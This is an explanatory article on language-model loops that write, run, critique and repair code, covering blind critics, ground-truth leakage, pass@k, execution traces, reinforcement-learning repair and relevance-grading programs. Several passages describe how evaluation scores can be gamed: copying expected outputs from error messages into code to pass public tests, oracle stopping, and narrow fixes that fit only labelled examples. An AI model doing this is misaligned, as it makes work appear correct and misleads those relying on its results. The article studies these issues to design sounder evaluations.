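# Language-model critics that check and repair generated code without seeing the ground truth

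## The parts of the loop and what each may see

A large language model can write a computer program from a description in plain English, and it can also point out faults in a program. A repair loop combines these abilities. One model writes the code, a computer runs it, a second model (or the same one under a different prompt) comments on the code and on what happened when it ran, and the first model revises. Researchers use such loops for ordinary programming tasks and for programs that label or extract data, such as a script that grades documents for relevance to a query. When the loop ends, they score the program against the correct answers, called the *ground truth*. These are the expected outputs of a set of tests or, for a labelling program, labels that people assigned by hand. The score means little if the models received the ground truth while repairing the code, so much of the research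 on these loops concerns what information each model receives.

The loop has four parts. The *writer* is the model that produces the program and its revisions. The *executor* is a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that runs the program and returns its outputs, error messages and test results. The *critic* is the model that reads the program and reports what is wrong with it. When the same model is both writer and critic and receives no outside evidence, its comments are called *self-critique*. The *scorer* compares the finished program's outputs with the correct ones and doesn't need a language model. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compares the writer to a patient and the critic to a doctor, with a third "refine" model providing the treatment. In code repair, the writer usually makes the repairs itself.

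### Once round the loop

Suppose an archive wants a function that pulls dates out of messy notes. The specification is short: given one line of text, return the date in it as year-month-day, or `None` (Python's value for "nothing") if it has no date. The writer also gets three lines with their correct outputs, and produces this:

```python
import re, calendar

def extract_date(text):
    m = re.search(r"(\d{1,2})/(\d{1,2})/(\d{4})", text)
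    if m:
        month, day, year = m.groups()
    else:
        m = re.search(r"(\d{1,2}) ([A-Za-z]+) (\d{4})", text)
        day, name, year = m.groups()
        month = list(calendar.month_name).index(name.capitalize())
    return f"{year}-{int(month):02d}-{int(day):02d}"
```

The function looks for three numbers with slashes between them. If it finds none, it looks for a number, a word and a year, and turns the word into a month.

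| Text | Correct output | First program | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rec'd 03/04/2021, J.S. | 2021-04-03 | 2021-03-04 | 2021-04-03 |
| see letter of 7 May 2020, p. 2 | 2020-05-07 | 2020-05-07 | 2020-05-07 |
| undated note, ref 88 | `None` | crash | `None` |
| File 12/88/1034, signed 9 June 2019 (held out) | 2019-06-09 | not run | 1034-88-12 |

The executor runs the function on the first three lines. One output is correct. Another is wrong because the program assumes the month comes first, while the archive puts the day first. That order is shown only in the example and isn't stated in the specification. On the undated note, the program crashes with the message `'NoneType' object has no attribute 'groups'` because the second search found nothing and the code tried to unpack the result anyway.

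The critic now receives the specification, the three examples, the code and these results. It tells the writer to swap `month` and `day` in the first branch and to return `None` when the second search finds nothing. The writer makes both changes, the executor runs the new version, and the loop stops because all three results are correct. Most loops also cap the number of rounds in case the tests never pass.

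After the loop ends, the scorer runs the function on lines that neither model has seen. One line contains a file number with slashes in it, and the repaired function reads it as a date, the 12th day of the 88th month of the year 1034. No run inside the loop had triggered this fault, though a good critic might have found it by reading the code. In a blind setup, the failure lowers the score and is not fed back into the loop. If someone showed the failure to the critic, or kept the loop running until the scorer reported no failures (*oracle stopping*), the line would no longer be a valid test.

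### The kinds of test, and where they came from

The three solved lines are *reference examples*, inputs with correct outputs that the writer and critic may read. They are also *visible tests*, whose results the loop may use while it repairs the program. A visible test is often a reference example too, but it need not be. A loop can report that a visible test failed without revealing the expected answer, and a model can write its own visible tests, which may be wrong. The line with the file number is a *held-out test*. It is used only for scoring, and its input, output and result all stay outside the loop. A *leak* is any route by which information about the held-out ground truth reaches the writer or critic, and a *blind critic* is one that receives no such information.

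This separation is older than language models. Programming contests began in the 1970s. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how competitors get a problem statement with one or more example tests, then submit to a server that runs hidden tests and reports whether the program passed them all, though not necessarily why it failed. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) used a similar setup for automatic program writing. Its system could try up to 100 candidates against the public tests and use compiler errors to find the faulty line, but it had to submit a single final program, which was then run on hidden tests as well. Language-model critics arrived in 2023, in several versions. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model draft, comment and revise for up to four rounds with no outside evidence. *Reflexion*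 (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model write up to six tests, run them, and keep a written reflection on its failures for the next attempt. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) prompted the model to explain its code in plain language and combined the explanation with the results of running the code. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave the critic tools, including a code interpreter.

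In the same year, Shinn and colleagues objected that Self-Debug relied on ground-truth tests, which in their view disqualified its single-attempt scores. The objection fits one of the three Self-Debug tasks well. For translating C++ into Python, the prompt contained all ten unit tests for each problem, so none were held out. For short Python problems, it contained one of the three tests and the other two stayed hidden. The database-query task had no tests.

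### Why run the code at all

A critic that only reads a program has to predict what it will do, and may be wrong. Running the program shows what it does on the input tested. In the date function, a critic can easily miss the bug in the line that unpacks the search result, because the line works on most texts, but a run with an empty result crashes. An executor can supply this evidence after the run, as an error message or a mismatch with the expected output, or during it, as the program's intermediate states. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) treats these as two separate forms of debugging.

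*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on contest programs. The model had to judge each program and, if it suspected a fault, produce an input on which the program would fail. It found failing inputs for 16% of the faulty programs without tools and 41% with a sandbox to run code in. On one batch in which every program was faulty, the model without tools rejected 87% of the programs but found failing inputs for only 17%. The 87% is weak evidence that it could find faults, because a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, found failing inputs for 76% of the faulty programs without tools.

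The 2023 experiments show the same pattern with smaller margins. Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust problems, of which it solved 60% alone and 68% with the full method of self-written tests and reflection. With reflection but no tests it solved only 52%, apparently because it could not tell when a program was already right and kept editing it. The eight-point gain amounts to four programs, so its direction is more reliable than its size. Gou and colleagues compared critics with and without an interpreter on programs that solve school mathematics problems. The accuracy of an older model, text-davinci-003, rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter and fell to 68.3% without it. The interpreter mattered less for ChatGPT, which improved from 72.5% to 78.2% with it and to 77.0% without it.

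Two papers test whether a model can do the executor's work by predicting what a program will do instead of running it. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave open-source coding models a program and formal rules for the language, and had them predict whether the program would finish or halt on an error. Accuracy was highest on short programs written by people and dropped sharply on longer, more complex ones. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models on written-out traces of real runs so that they could simulate their own candidate programs and choose among them, which raised correctness by up to 5.5%. Training can therefore improve simulation, but a simulated run is still a prediction, and running the code in a sandbox takes few resources.

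### Why passing is weaker than being correct

A set of tests checks a program on only a few inputs. If the archive's held-out lines had contained no file numbers, the repaired date function could have passed on all of them with the fault still in it. Wrong programs often pass every test. Li and colleagues picked 50 solved problems from each of several benchmarks and, for each problem, inspected by hand one program that had passed every test. The share of these programs that were wrong was 30% on HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems with about eight tests each, and 60% on APPS, a larger collection. In their own contest data, generating many more tests and dropping poorly covered problems cut the rate from 62% to 4%.

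Tests for larger software tasks also let wrong code pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug fixes and feature changes. The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the AI-written patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). In one task, the code had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so it passed 25 patches that didn't convert the password to text and would fail if it were stored as a number.

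Tests can also reject correct programs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that, before their main evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference solution, and revised or removed those tests. Failing a sound test proves that a program is faulty, but passing shows only that these tests found no fault, so even a perfectly blind score is an estimate of correctness.

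### pass@k

The usual unit for reporting such scores is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, give the standard way to estimate it. Draw *n* programs for a problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the number *c* that pass, and compute

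$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* programs drawn from the *n* all fail. If three of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, which is too low.

Pass@k assumes that somebody who knows the test results picks the winning program, so a high score does not mean that a user would end up with a working one. The best model in that 2021 paper solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples, at least one passed for 77.5% of problems, but when the researchers chose one of the 100 by the model's own confidence, without looking at the tests, the figure was 44.5%. The 33-point difference comes from knowing the test results. A repair loop also generates several programs per problem, so it matters whether its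 score refers to the one program it submits or to the best of all its drafts. Li and colleagues separated the two with a measure called *n@k*, which lets the system generate *k* programs but submit only *n* of them, ten in their main setting, to the hidden tests.

### What a blind setup permits

| Party | Specification | Reference examples | Program text | Run output and visible-test results | Held-out inputs | Ground truth and held-out results |
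|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Executor | no need | yes, to run as tests | yes | produces them | no | no |
| Critic | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Scorer | no need | no need | final version only | no need | yes | yes |

The critic that Deng and colleagues built has less access than the table allows. It gets the problem statement, the program and a sandbox for running tests it writes itself. It cannot access the official tests, the reference solution or the software that checks outputs, and it gets no feedback on whether the failing input it proposed really makes the program fail.

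Separating what the loop may see from what it may not is harder for labelling programs, because the texts to be labelled are usually visible and only the labels are secret. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs that grade documents for relevance to a search topic, with human assessors' grades as ground truth. In the main method, the model receives the topic, the official grading guidelines, graded passages from three other topics, and five ungraded passages from the current topic. The sandbox blocks network access and calls to other models. A program that crashes or breaks the rules gets one repair. The researchers froze the prompts before they touched the test collections.

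Those five ungraded passages come from the pool that the program will later label. A critic that read them would still be blind to the grades, but a strict scorer would exclude them from the count. The prompt also gives the share of documents in each grade. For five of the seven collections, these shares come from topics the researchers excluded from scoring. For the two collections used for development, they come from those collections' own human labels, so the writer does see a little of the ground truth in aggregate. A variant of the method adds up to 16 human grades for the topic itself to the prompt. The passages with those grades are then reference examples, and only the rest of the pool can count as held out.

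## Repairing code from execution errors

Many repair loops have no separate critic. A script pastes the error message into a new prompt, and the model that wrote the code has to diagnose and fix the error. Researchers use this setup as a baseline for evaluating richer kinds of feedback.

### The repair algorithm

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, writes the loop in two equations. Let $M$ be the model, $p$ the problem, $c_i$ the program after $i$ repairs and $e_i$ the error that $c_i$ produces when it runs. Then

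$$c_0 = M(p), \qquad c_i = M(p,\, c_{i-1},\, e_{i-1}).$$

As a procedure, with $N$ as the limit on repair rounds:

```
repair(p, tests, N):
    c = M(p)                    # first program, c_0
    for i = 1 to N:
        e = run(c, tests)       # empty if every test passes
        if e is empty:
            return c
        c = M(p, c, e)          # repaired program, c_i
    return c                    # out of rounds
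```

Arimbur set $N$ to 4, so the model wrote at most five programs per problem. Each repair prompt contained the problem, the latest program and its error message, but no earlier attempts.

The loop can get stuck because of this short memory. If the model returns the program unchanged, the error and the next prompt will be the same too, and a model that always picks its most likely output will repeat itself until the rounds run out. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, looked at the tasks that an ordinary repair loop had failed to solve on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, and found identical resubmissions 28% of the time.

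Keeping the whole conversation in the prompt helps the model avoid repeating the same type of failure. In *A-PROS*, Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran their system on 47 contest problems twice, once with the full history and once with only the latest failure and the critic's latest hint. With GPT-5 writing the code, 11.8% of repairs ended in the same type of failure as the previous attempt with the history, compared with 41.8% without it. The system solved 19 problems with the history and 14 without, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

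In the procedure above, only the test run can end the loop early. *ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) keeps that rule even though its system includes a reviewer model. The reviewer comments on each program but cannot reject it, because in early development a confident but mistaken reviewer blocked correct code.

### What an error message contains

| Failure | What the message gives | What the model must still work out |
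|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | the place where Python could not parse the program | usually little, unless the program is cut off or badly indented |
| Missing name | the undefined name and the line that uses it | whether to define it, import it or correct it |
| Type error | the line and the operation that failed | where the wrong kind of value came from |
| Timeout | that time ran out | whether the program is stuck or merely slow, and where |
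| Failed assertion, with values | the input, the expected output and the actual output | which line produced the wrong value, and why |
| Failed hidden test | that a test failed | all of the above, including the input |

An assertion is a line in a test that compares the program's output with the correct output. When a program crashes, the error usually appears close to the fault, but an assertion fails after the program has run to the end, and the error message points to the same line of the test wherever the fault is.

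Adnan and Kuhn put this in terms of information theory. Treat the fault as one unknown line $L$ among $n$ equally likely lines. Finding it takes $\log_2 n$ bits, or 5 bits for 32 lines. Let $\tau$ be the full record of a run (its *trace*), $y$ the output, and $b$ the pass-or-fail verdict. The trace determines the output and, for a given test, the output determines the verdict, so information about the fault can only shrink along the way:

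$$I(L;b) \le I(L;y) \le I(L;\tau).$$

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and usually far less. If exactly one of 1,000 equally likely edits is correct and the model tries one, the verdict provides about 0.011 bits on average, because it will almost certainly be "failed".

The inequality describes how much a model could learn from each kind of feedback, which may be more than it does learn, and it covers only information about *where* the fault is. In the date example, a trace would have shown the program putting the month first, as the writer intended. Only the expected output revealed that this was a mistake. Expected outputs are therefore the most useful part of many assertion messages, but for the same reason, showing them to the model leaks test information if the test was meant to be held out.

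The model can also reread the code, which may be enough to repair small faults. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) tested this on Java programs with planted faults. When the fault stopped the program from compiling, the model repaired 94% of programs with the compiler's message and 92% with a simple message. For logical faults, it repaired 82% with test output and 86% with the simple message, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the compiler faults were syntax errors, which a model can spot without help.

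### Repair rates by error type

Arimbur ran the plain loop with seven models on two sets of short Python problems, the 164 in HumanEval and 257 from MBPP. The figures are the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt, after two repairs and after four.

| Model | HumanEval: first | two repairs | four repairs | MBPP: first | two repairs | four repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
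| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the gain.

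Only part of these gains comes from debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, but it started low partly because its written reasoning got mixed up with its code, and the script that extracts the program sometimes failed. Some of its repairs were probably just more cleanly formatted replies. On MBPP, the first prompt contained only a function signature and a short description, so the first error message may have been the first information the model received about what the tests required. That would help explain why the gains on MBPP are so much larger.

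The repair rates roughly follow the table of error messages. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of missing-name errors, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of failed assertions. The messages probably don't explain all of this difference, because a program with a missing name may be otherwise correct, whereas a failed assertion often means that the model misunderstood the problem. On MBPP, which has shorter problems, the models repaired more of the failed assertions, about 63%.

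Failed assertions therefore make up a growing share of the remaining failures as the loop continues. When Adnan and Kuhn ran a similar loop with five repairs, failed assertions accounted for 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench and all 40 on HumanEval.

A more basic limit is that Arimbur scored the programs with the same tests whose errors went back to the model. Arimbur calls the measure "cumulative pass@1", but it counts a problem as solved if any of up to five programs passes those tests, and the attempts stop once one does. The study shows that models can use error messages to pass the tests that produced them, but not how many of the repaired programs would pass new tests. Extra attempts alone may also account for much of the gain. In a side comparison on HumanEval with four of the models, five independent attempts without error messages scored between 3.6 points lower and 3.1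 points higher than the repair loop.

### Traces, debuggers and explanations

If an assertion message reveals little about where the fault is, the obvious remedy is to show the model what happened during the run. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (Haque, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a search function should return 6 and the message is "Expected 6 but got None". The trace shows the program setting `index` to 0, defining an inner function called `helper`, and then returning `None`. This makes it clear that the program never calls `helper`, whereas the message alone fits many other faults.

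Without an execution trace, the model has to work out each step of the run itself, and the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. Adnan and Kuhn calculate that a model that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting 50 steps right in a row.

There are several ways to present a trace. LDB, a debugger that Zhong, Wang and Shang published in 2024, cuts the program into blocks, records the variables after each block, and has the model check the blocks one by one. Adnan and Kuhn provide traces only for failed assertions, writing the values into the program as comments next to the lines that produced them. They tested this on tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve in an initial attempt and five repairs. The models retried each task with up to six new programs, either receiving a trace after each failed assertion or making six independent attempts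 without feedback.

| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | Solved with one trace | Solved with traces of all failing tests | Solved by fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 299 | 261 | 227 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 449 | 22 | 20 | 29 |

On BigCodeBench, attempts using the trace solved 29.5% of the tasks, and fresh attempts solved 22.4%. The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for the trace, but the counts for the four models add up to 299. The trace also cut identical resubmissions from 28% to 8%. The loop had access to all tests on BigCodeBench and HumanEval, so these scores have the same limitation as Arimbur's.

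On contest problems the trace didn't help, even when Adnan and Kuhn counted only the public tests, for which the model saw the failing input and the trace. After ordinary repair, 27.8% of tasks passed those tests, compared with 28.5% after repair with the trace. They argue that contest programs more often fail because the whole approach is wrong, in which case the trace accurately records a program doing the wrong thing. This is plausible and fits the date example, but they did not sort the failures by cause.

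Repair with one trace also solved more tasks than repair with several on all three benchmarks, and it used fewer tokens, the word fragments that models process. Haque and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that adding a trace beat the prompts without one in only two of six combinations of model and dataset. On two of the three datasets, failed repairs tended to have longer traces. Having a model shorten the trace first gave more consistent gains.

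An option that takes fewer resources is to ask the model to explain the bug before fixing it. Arimbur compared three prompts over two repair rounds on HumanEval: a plain request for a fix, a request to explain the bug in a sentence or two and then fix it, and a request to reason through the error, its cause and the fix. The gains were 6.7, 11.0 and 12.2 points respectively for Llama 3.3 70B, and 9.8, 10.4 and 11.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts ranked in the same order for Qwen3 32B, so explaining probably helps. The size of the benefit is less certain because results varied between sessions. With the same plain prompt and number of repairs, Llama 3.3 70B reached 90.9% in the main experiment and 87.8% in this one.

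Advice from another model can help more than test feedback, depending on what that model knows. In *FeedbackEval* (2025), models repaired 57.9% of programs in one round with test feedback and 62.9% with advice from a simulated expert. The expert had access to the correct solution, so the five-point difference is a poor guide to how much a critic without that access could help.

### Which critics help on contest problems

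Tabassum and colleagues compared three critics: DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length; Llama 3.3 70B, a general model; and Codestral, a model specialised in code. GPT-4 or GPT-5 wrote C++ programs for 167 problems from the World Finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, and 200 problems of intermediate difficulty from the contest site Codeforces. An online judge ran the programs. After each failure, a critic received the problem, the code and the judge's report, and wrote a hint without rewriting the program. The model that wrote the program could revise it up to three times.

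| Problems solved | ICPC, GPT-5 | ICPC, GPT-4 | Codeforces, GPT-5 | Codeforces, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 39 | 15 | 41–44 | 18–20 |
| With DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 38 | 82 | 52 |
| With Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 34 | 77 | 47 |
| With Codestral | 85 | 31 | 73 | 42 |

One Codeforces problem shows how the choice of critic can affect a repair. The task is to list every possible sum of neighbouring elements in a long array, and GPT-4's first program gave wrong answers. With Llama as the critic, the suggestion was to loop over all stretches of the array, which is correct but slow, and GPT-4's next three programs all ran out of time. With DeepSeek-R1 as the critic, GPT-4 ran out of time once, then gave another wrong answer, and on its last attempt found a fast method that the judge accepted.

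Across all the problems, though, the choice of critic made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 came first and Codestral last in all four columns, but when Tabassum and colleagues tested the differences between critics on the Codeforces problems, none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They take the consistent order as evidence of a true ranking. It is some evidence, but the four columns are not independent trials because they share problems and critics. The choice of writer mattered far more. Averaged over the critics, GPT-5 solved 38.7% of the Codeforces problems and GPT-4 solved 23.5%.

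This comparison doesn't show whether a critic's hint is better than the judge's report alone, because every arm had a critic. The critics could also see some of the ground truth. For the ICPC problems, the researchers used a high-rated account that could see the judge's hidden tests, and the prompts could include the failing input and its expected output. The same judge then scored the next program.

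### Training on execution feedback

All the methods so far change only the prompt. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained the model to make better use of error messages. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and is updated to make attempts that earn higher rewards more likely.

The model gets a contest problem and up to three attempts. After each attempt, the system runs the public tests and returns any failures: the input with the expected and actual output, a crash report, or a note that the program ran out of time or memory. The attempts end when the public tests pass or the third one is used up. Only then do the private tests run, and they help set the reward:

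$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final program passes all public and private tests} \\ -1 & \text{if it fails any of them} \\ -0.2 & \text{for a response without valid code} \end{cases}$$

A further term penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point. Gehring and colleagues separated the public tests from the private ones because a model that sees an expected output in an error message could copy it into the next program. Such a program passes the public test but fails the private ones, so it earns −1. The private tests of the training problems influence the model through the reward, but the final evaluation uses different problems.

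Training raised the share of the 165 evaluation problems solved with one submission after up to three attempts from 10.5% to 16.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.5% to 40.1% for the 70B version. Before training, the 8B model did slightly worse with feedback than with three independent attempts (10.5% against 11.8%), and both models often returned the same code despite the error message. After training, both did clearly better with feedback than without.

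Two further experiments suggest that the trained models use the feedback. When Gehring and colleagues replaced it with errors from an unrelated program, the models repaired fewer programs and pass@1 fell. Pass@10 fell only slightly, because ten varied attempts give a model many chances to succeed by luck. When they trained the 8B model without public-test feedback, it solved 10.9% of the problems instead of 16.0%.

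RLEF rewards only the end of a conversation, so a failed first program gets no credit of its own for exposing a useful error. *MURPHY* (2025) changes this. The model writes several programs per problem, each failed program gets several repairs, and the result is a tree. Rewards then flow back up it. In the version that worked best, a program's reward $R$ is either its own score $s$ or the highest reward among its repairs, whichever is larger. For a program $c$ with repairs $c'_1$ to $c'_k$,

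$$R(c) = \max\{s(c),\, R(c'_1),\, \dots,\, R(c'_k)\}.$$ A program that passes a fifth of the tests scores 0.2, but if one of its repairs passes them all, its reward becomes 1. That is as much as a correct first attempt would earn, so the rule could weaken the incentive to get the program right straight away. In the experiments, first-attempt scores mostly held up, with a loss of 1.3 points for one model on MBPP. With three attempts, visible tests for feedback and hidden tests for scoring, the method beat the strongest alternative by up to 6.2 points.

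Those alternatives included µCode, which trains a separate model to score candidate programs. On contest problems, the comparison also included ReVeal, which trains one model both to write code and to check it. MURPHY did better than both, and its training took about 11 hours, compared with 23 for ReVeal on the same hardware. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, and rewards the model both for correct code and for reflecting on its code efficiently.

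## What a few reference examples can and cannot settle

A repair loop corrects the faults that its visible tests expose, and for many tasks the only visible tests are three or four reference examples. Each example rules out only the programs that return a different output for that input, so many wrong programs still pass them all.

Let $H$ be the set of programs that the writer might produce from the specification, and let $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$ be the examples. The programs that survive are

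$$V_k = \{\,p \in H : p(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i \le k\,\}.$$

Adding an example can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The loop stops at the first program it reaches in $V_k$, which may not be the one the user wanted.

*Programming by example* is the task of writing a program from input-output pairs. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, tested language models on lists, strings and graphics, and found that pretrained models did poorly. Further training on the task helped a lot, provided the test problems resembled the training problems. A repair loop has an easier job because it usually also has a written specification, which rules out many programs even without examples.

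### Two programs that agree on every example

The specification for the archive's date function asks for "the date" in a line of text. Suppose a helper called `all_dates` returns every valid date in a line, in order of appearance. Two short functions then fit the three reference examples equally well:

```python
def first_date(text):
    dates = all_dates(text)
    return dates[0] if dates else None

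def last_date(text):
    dates = all_dates(text)
    return dates[-1] if dates else None
```

| Text | `first_date` | `last_date` |
|---|---|---|
| Rec'd 03/04/2021, J.S. | 2021-04-03 | 2021-04-03 |
| see letter of 7 May 2020, p. 2 | 2020-05-07 | 2020-05-07 |
| undated note, ref 88 | `None` | `None` |
| Rec'd 03/04/2021, answered 12/04/2021 (not an example) | 2021-04-03 | 2021-04-12 |

Both functions pass all three visible tests, so the executor reports no failure and the loop stops. A critic could notice that the specification doesn't cover lines with two dates, but it would have to guess which date is intended. A fourth example with two dates would settle that question but not others, such as how to read a two-digit year.

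A few examples are a weak filter, as a rough calculation shows. A program that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs passes $k$ randomly drawn examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. If it is wrong on one input in ten, it passes three examples 73% of the time, four examples 66% of the time and sixteen examples 19% of the time. Getting below 5% takes 29 examples. This calculation applies to a single program fixed in advance, but a loop that revises until the examples pass gives wrong programs more chances to get through.

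Examples can also contain accidental patterns. *PBE Meets LLM* (2025) describes a table-conversion task in which the second values in the example rows happened to be consecutive numbers starting from one. The model treated these values as row numbers and wrote a program that used them as positions in a list. The program worked on the example table but crashed on the test table, where the values were not consecutive.

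Incorrect programs can also pass larger test sets, though less often than they pass a few examples. In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote the tests in a training set based on how candidate programs behaved on them, so that the tests would separate the candidates better. Pass@1 fell from 43.80% to 31.22%.

### ExecJudges: programs that grade search results

In labelling tasks, the specification is often a set of guidelines that people have to interpret, which leaves even more for the examples to settle. The relevance-grading programs of Agichtein and colleagues show how much a few labels can do. In the basic version of their method, ExecJudges, Claude Opus 5.5 writes the programs using the guidelines and graded passages from other topics, without seeing any grades from the current topic.

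The program doesn't choose the grade directly. It answers four yes-or-no questions about each passage: whether it is on the subject, whether it has some answer, whether it has the exact answer, and whether it is mainly about the query. A fixed formula turns these answers into a grade $g$:

$$g = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the passage is off the subject} \\ 1 & \text{if it is on the subject but has no answer} \\ 3 & \text{if it has the exact answer and is mainly about the query} \\ 2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

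The model writes three programs independently, and the final grade is the mean of their grades, rounded down. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program looks for a sentence with a founding phrase and the year 1865 or 1878. A passage that dates the founding to 1865 got a 3 from all three programs and from the human assessor. A passage about 1878, when the name came into use, got 1, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.67, which rounds down to 0, the same grade the assessor gave.

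Agichtein and colleagues measure agreement with the assessors by *Krippendorff's alpha*,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same grades were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The version they use also counts a 0 in place of a 3 as a bigger disagreement than a 2 in place of a 3. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. In one of their collections, 71% of the passages have grade 0, so a program that gave everything a 0 would be right 71% of the time, but its alpha would be below zero.

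The table shows alpha on three yearly collections from TREC Deep Learning, a series of search evaluations with human grades from the US standards institute NIST. The scores leave out the labelled passages.

| Labels from the current topic | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.483 | 0.653 |
| 3 top search hits | 0.612 | 0.514 | 0.663 |
| 4 (one per grade) | 0.694 | 0.587 | 0.708 |
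| 8 (two per grade) | 0.704 | 0.618 | 0.729 |
| 12 (three per grade) | 0.734 | 0.625 | 0.747 |
| 16 (four per grade) | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.750 |

Sixteen labels raised alpha by 0.096 to 0.166. More than half of each gain came from the first four labels, and the last four added at most 0.024.

The likely reason is that the guidelines don't specify where the assessors drew the lines between grades, and one passage per grade shows roughly where those lines are. One query in the 2022 collection is for an example of what a family advocate does. The programs written without labels gave a 2 mainly to passages that name family or parent advocates. The labelled passages with a grade of 2 included some about victim advocates and nurse advocates, and the programs written with those labels accepted other advocates who work with families or children.

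The labels also corrected some serious misreadings. Without them, 26% of the passages that assessors had graded 3 in the 2019 collection got a 0 from the programs, as did 28% in the 2020 collection. With 16 labels, these figures were 1.2% and 8.1%. Four topics in each year accounted for at least 90% of the errors made without labels, so the labels helped most with these errors on a few topics that the writer had misunderstood.

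Labels can't help with wording the writer never thought of. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program searched for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge". One relevant passage explains the idea by comparing anything in a wall that isn't insulation to a bridge for heat and cold. It contains none of the three phrases, and the programs gave it a 0 both with no labels and with 16 labels.

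Much of the programs' performance still comes from the guidelines and the writer's own knowledge. A small classifier trained on the same four labels reached only 0.582, 0.465 and 0.513, lower than the programs written without labels. The writer's ability also matters. When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the programs, 16 labels raised alpha to 0.521, 0.467 and 0.438, still below what Opus achieved without labels.

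The gain varies between collections. In tests on two held-out collections, 16 labels raised alpha only from 0.392 to 0.424 on Robust04, which has longer documents, but from 0.549 to 0.702 on the 2022 Deep Learning collection.

### Showing the writer its mistakes

The 16 labels help the writer a lot, but also showing it which of those passages its program got wrong barely changed results on other passages. Agichtein and colleagues had the writer revise each program after seeing its errors on the 16 labelled passages. Errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, while alpha on the other passages changed by +0.002, −0.005 and +0.006 in the three years.

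The programs misgraded 9–12% of the 16 passages, which is between one and two per program, so a typical revision fixed about one. The writer already had all 16 grades when it wrote the program, so the program's errors showed where its rules had failed but added no new information about how the assessors grade. A revision can fix one passage by adding a narrow exception that may never apply to another.

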